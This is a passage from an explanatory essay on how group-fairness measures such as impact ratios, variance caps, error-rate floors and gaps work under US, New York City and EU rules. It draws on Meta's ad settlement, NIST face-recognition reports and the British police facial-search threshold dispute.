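In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. It gave agencies that enforce the fair-lending and fair-housing laws 45 days to review their pending cases. It also withdrew presidential approval from parts of the Justice Department's rules for organisations that receive federal money.

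An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, had been interpreting that law unconstitutionally. The office argued that liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. A floor for each group wouldn't fully avoid this objection, since an employer might still change a tool because of one racial group's results.

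The opinion would make all three steps harder for workers. It would presume that tests and other requirements are job-related, and would require workers to prove both what caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. According to the National Law Review, equal effectiveness would include cost and ease of administration. An employer might then defeat a proposal to collect more data on group B by showing that it costs too much, even if the data would improve the tool for everyone.

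The opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The four-fifths ratio may not last as long. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, so the Guidelines would still apply in December 2026. The EEOC says that rescinding them would not affect how other agencies use them.

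### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer must have had the tool independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the same calculation as the four-fifths ratio, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

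An employer could raise the lowest ratio by selecting fewer people from the most-selected group. But the published summary must also give the selection rates, so anyone comparing two years' audits could see that one group's rate had fallen and no other group's had risen.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Apart from ties, half of all applicants score above it. If fewer people in A do, more people in other groups must, so this version of the ratio can't improve through levelling down. But neither version measures accuracy. A tool that scored applicants at random would have impact ratios close to one for any large group.

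### Indirect discrimination and the AI Act

European Union law bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. An employer or lender can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The directives don't set a required ratio between groups' outcomes. If a less harmful method would achieve the aim equally well, the current one is hard to defend as necessary, so performance matters under this test much as it does in the American search for a less discriminatory alternative.

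Worsening one group's treatment can sometimes satisfy European equality law. In *Smith v Avdel Systems* (1994), a case about unequal pension ages, the EU's Court of Justice allowed an employer to raise women's pension age to match men's for future service. For service between the Court's earlier ruling against unequal pensions and that change, the employer had to give men the women's better terms. The case concerned direct discrimination in pay, so it is only a guide to how a court would treat a classifier.

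The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documentation must state the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups they intend it to be used on. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must also describe performance for those groups. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

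These requirements concern levels of accuracy. A developer who made a system worse for group A would have to report a lower accuracy for A, and would be no closer to an appropriate level for B. But the Act doesn't set a number, so it doesn't yet give any group a definite floor.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline for a particular system therefore depends on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

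### Meta's advertising settlement

A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department shows what can happen when a legal target is a gap. Meta's software chooses which users see an advertisement, and earlier research had found that it showed some advertisements for jobs and education disproportionately to certain groups. The settlement requires Meta to limit this for housing advertisements. For each one, Meta calculates a "variance":

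variance = ½ × sum over groups of | group's share of all recent ad views in the eligible audience − group's share of this ad's views |

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views, but women receive 600 of an advertisement's 1,000 views. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by showing the advertisement to women 200 fewer times, without showing it to men any more often.

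The settlement sets targets for what share of advertisements must meet the limit. For example, among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the variance must be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of them and by estimated race for 81%. The settlement sets no minimum for the total number of views. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out two further weaknesses. First, showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. Second, because every advertisement counts the same, Meta could meet the targets while leaving out the largest ones. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views.

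The researchers then tested Meta's system with real advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran two copies of each advertisement, spending $20 on each copy over 24 hours, and labelled one copy as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. They repeated this with different audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the advertisements that ran with the system on. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average and each person reached cost 12% more, and these figures don't depend on that estimate. For the hair product, whose audience the researchers expected to be mainly Black women, both groups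 saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons.

This loss was avoidable. When the researchers split the same $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the advertisements nearly always reached more people in each group than they did with Meta's system. Advertisers often don't know their audience's race, so Meta might have to split the budget for them. The researchers also suggest requiring that the system not reduce an advertisement's total views. This would rule out levelling down, but it would not guarantee a minimum for each group.

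### How NIST reports face-recognition errors

Face recognition is unusual because public bodies publish its error levels by group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from many developers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false matches, in which an algorithm wrongly links photographs of two different people, for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. The table, last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's lowest and highest group rates, their ratio, and several other measures of spread. Readers can therefore apply either a worst-group standard or a gap measure.

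Ratios can make a better algorithm look worse. Suppose one algorithm has false-match rates of 0.001% and 0.01% for two groups, and another has rates of 0.05% and 0.1%. The first is better for both groups, but its ratio is 10 and the second's is 2. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes NIST's concern about such comparisons. The leading candidate measure at the time was the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, which still favours the second algorithm here because it scores 1.4 and the first scores 3.2.

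NIST reduces the problem by setting each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false-match rate is 0.003%. If that overall rate m is the simple average of two groups' rates and r is the ratio between them, the higher rate is

highest rate = 2m × r / (1 + r)

This rises with r, so the ratio and the worst-group rate rank algorithms in the same order when there are two groups, though they can disagree when there are 50. A developer also can't hide a general decline in accuracy, because at a fixed false-match rate the decline causes more missed matches, which NIST also reports.

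NIST reports missed matches separately by region of birth. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for example when poor lighting underexposes darker skin. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good, so better cameras alone can't remove those differences, but better algorithms may. In its 2019 study, NIST found that the most equitable algorithms for searching a database were also among the most accurate.

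### The British police face search

British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match an image of an unknown person, such as a still from CCTV. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The algorithm scores how similar two faces are, and a threshold sets the lowest score that counts as a possible match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

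In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. Here the TPR is the share of searches for people in the database that find them, and the FPR is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody. The table compares six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women.

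| Threshold | Highest group FPR | FPR gap | Lowest group TPR | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, every group | 0 points | over 99% | under 1 point |
| 0.70 | 71.6%, Black women | 63.2 points | 99.5%, white women | 0.5 points |
| 0.75 | 38.5%, Black women | 36.9 points | 98.9%, white women | 1.1 points |
| 0.80 | 9.9%, Black women | 9.9 points | 98.6%, white women | 1.0 point |
| 0.85 | 1.2%, Black women | 1.2 points | 95.3%, Black men | 4.3 points |
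| 0.90 | 0%, every group | 0 points | 83.0%, Black men | 16.0 points |

A threshold of 0.90 and no threshold at all would tie under a rule that minimised the FPR gap. Without a threshold, every search for a person who isn't in the database returns somebody else, so every group has an FPR of 100%. Equalized odds would break the tie in favour of no threshold, because the TPRs are also almost equal without one.

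The ratio between groups' FPRs is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold. Black women's FPR is about 5 times white women's at a threshold of 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and 99 times at 0.80. By that measure, raising the threshold makes the system less fair, although it makes false matches rarer for everyone, as the laboratory also points out.

A cap on the highest group FPR, or a floor on the lowest group TPR, avoids these results if the police also choose the best threshold the rule allows. The next table applies each rule to the same five thresholds, from 0.70 to 0.90, with none added for the gap rule. The last two columns show how each rule affects the groups with most at stake.

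| Rule | Threshold | False matches per 1,000 searches, Black women | Missed matches per 1,000 searches, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest FPR gap | 0.90 or none | 0 or 1,000 | 170 or almost none |
| FPR of at most 10%, then highest TPR | 0.80 | 99 | 11 |
| FPR of at most 2%, then highest TPR | 0.85 | 12 | 47 |
| TPR of at least 98%, then lowest FPR | 0.80 | 99 | 11 |
| TPR of at least 95%, then lowest FPR | 0.85 | 12 | 47 |

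The false matches are per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, and the missed matches are per 1,000 searches for people in it. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents 87 false matches for Black women and adds 36 missed matches for Black men. Raising it again to 0.90 prevents only 12 more false matches and adds another 123 missed ones. The case for 0.85 over 0.90 is strong unless a false match does far more harm than a missed suspect. A floor alone would be too weak, because even a floor of 99% permits a threshold of 0.70.

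If the police required an FPR of at most 2% and a TPR of at least 98% for every group, none of the tested thresholds would meet both requirements, and they would need a better algorithm.

The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so the estimate of their FPR at 0.80 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives every search more chances of a false match.

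The test groups people by the face that the police search for, but a false match harms somebody else, whose photograph is in the database. The two people usually belong to the same group. The groups' shares of false matches also depend on how often the police search for each one. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the people whom the algorithm wrongly ranked first and white men 4%. If each group's share of searches instead matched its share of arrests, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%. Black women would still be over-represented, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

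The laboratory's own standard is closer to a gap measure than to a floor. Under that standard, a system is equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected. A system is more likely to pass the significance test if the study is small, which is also a weakness of the "optimist" test described earlier.

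### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

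We can't tell from this number alone whether the higher threshold was a mistake, because it combines lost true matches with avoided false ones. In the laboratory's test, the system found 92% of the people who were in the database even at the strictest threshold, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But the volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality. True matches would score lower with blurred CCTV images, so a high threshold could miss many more of them. To settle this, the police would need to count how many leads at each threshold turned out to be right.

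The Home Office and the police council wouldn't disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and at those thresholds Black women's FPR was roughly 10% or more. A trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the results became public, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

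The police could also have upgraded their software instead of moving the threshold. They were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, as Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The manufacturer says its upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, but the laboratory tested only the old version.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which every group had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero. A gap rule, a cap and a floor would all accept any threshold in that range. But the laboratory used the same volunteers and a database of about the same size. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so even if none of them had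 a false match, the true rate for Black women could be as high as 5%. At a threshold outside the range, where the overall FPR was 5%, the FPR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The police will still need to check error levels by group on their own images and full database before they set the threshold.
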